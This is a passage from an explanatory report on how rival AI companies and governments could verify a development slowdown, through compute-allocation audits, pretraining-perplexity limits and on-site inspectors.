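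A developer might also have outside companies do some of its research, or use a competitor's AI models for it. The other company would then report that computing, probably as serving customers. Financial reporting would not solve this by itself, because a company's accounts leave out its suppliers and often its joint ventures. The developer's disclosure would have to cover all the computing that contributes to its research, whoever owns the chips.

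Financial auditors could help detect hidden computing because they already examine chip purchases, leases and cloud bills. If a company paid for $10 billion of computing in a quarter but its logs accounted for only $8 billion, the auditor could ask about the difference. Comparing spending with logs would be harder to evade than a check of the logs alone, although it would miss computing that someone else paid for.

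The published shares of compute reveal little about how to train a model, but the logs behind them could expose trade secrets by identifying every experiment. Anthropic, which redacted much of METR's evidence, would probably insist that only the auditor see the logs. Some customers' contracts also prevent the developer from keeping what they send. The logs would contain no transcripts for those customers, so the auditor would have to confirm in some other way that the customers were real.

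Companies have shown they will give up some secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the company's pretraining results would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Compute allocation may be easier to share. Anthropic has called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

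### How accurate the audit would have to be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to slow would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If this means six percentage points of total computing, a company that reported 15% could be using up to 21%.

In the Greenblatt model, with research labor held constant, cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% slows progress to 51% of its previous rate, and cutting it to 21% slows progress to 60%. A company that exploited the full margin of error would therefore gain an advantage over honest rivals but still progress much more slowly than before.

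Rivals also need to know how often a company could fool the auditor completely. In the earlier example, a rival that initially saw a 5% chance that a company was slowing down needed evidence 38 times as likely to come from a company that was slowing as from one that wasn't. If 95% of slowing companies would publish a low audited share, no more than 2.5% of companies that weren't slowing could publish one. Many of those companies would never try to, which makes the auditor's job easier. But the temptation would be greatest when rivals were deciding whether to slow down, and nobody has yet shown that an auditor of AI workloads can meet that standard.

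### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki suggested that developers instead agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They would not cross the limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Because the limits would apply to the models themselves, they would still work if a company found a way to train better models with less compute.

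*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log perplexity reaches 0.70 to 0.68. At the recent rate, OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks, less than the time between two quarterly reports.

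Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw problems with using loss as a limit. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure and which has its own safety problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explained.

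Companies' figures also aren't directly comparable. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's perplexity looks lower. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. An auditor could do so by testing every model on the same text and dividing each model's total prediction error by the number of characters.

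In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover conclude that limiting perplexity would help, but less than other proposals. They worry that companies could manipulate the measure and would save better algorithms for when the limit is lifted. They concede that reallocating compute has a similar weakness, since a company can move its chips back to capabilities research. A rival would therefore want frequent reports under either scheme.

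### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Inspectors could check what a company is doing instead of relying on a published figure. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's frontier laboratories. The inspectors could walk around the sites, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing use. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing that companies declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

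Inspections would cover private Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, which aren't subject to American reporting rules. Inspectors could also resolve many disputes about capabilities work by asking the people doing it. One objection is that a rival government would learn the laboratories' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal them fairly easily. That may be true, but a government that believed it might prefer to spend money on better security before admitting foreign inspectors.

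Amodei's November essay called for a less intrusive version. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to require testing, auditing and outside evaluators with employee-like access. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. The evaluators could check a compute report before the company filed it, and a legal requirement would cover OpenAI even if it never went public.
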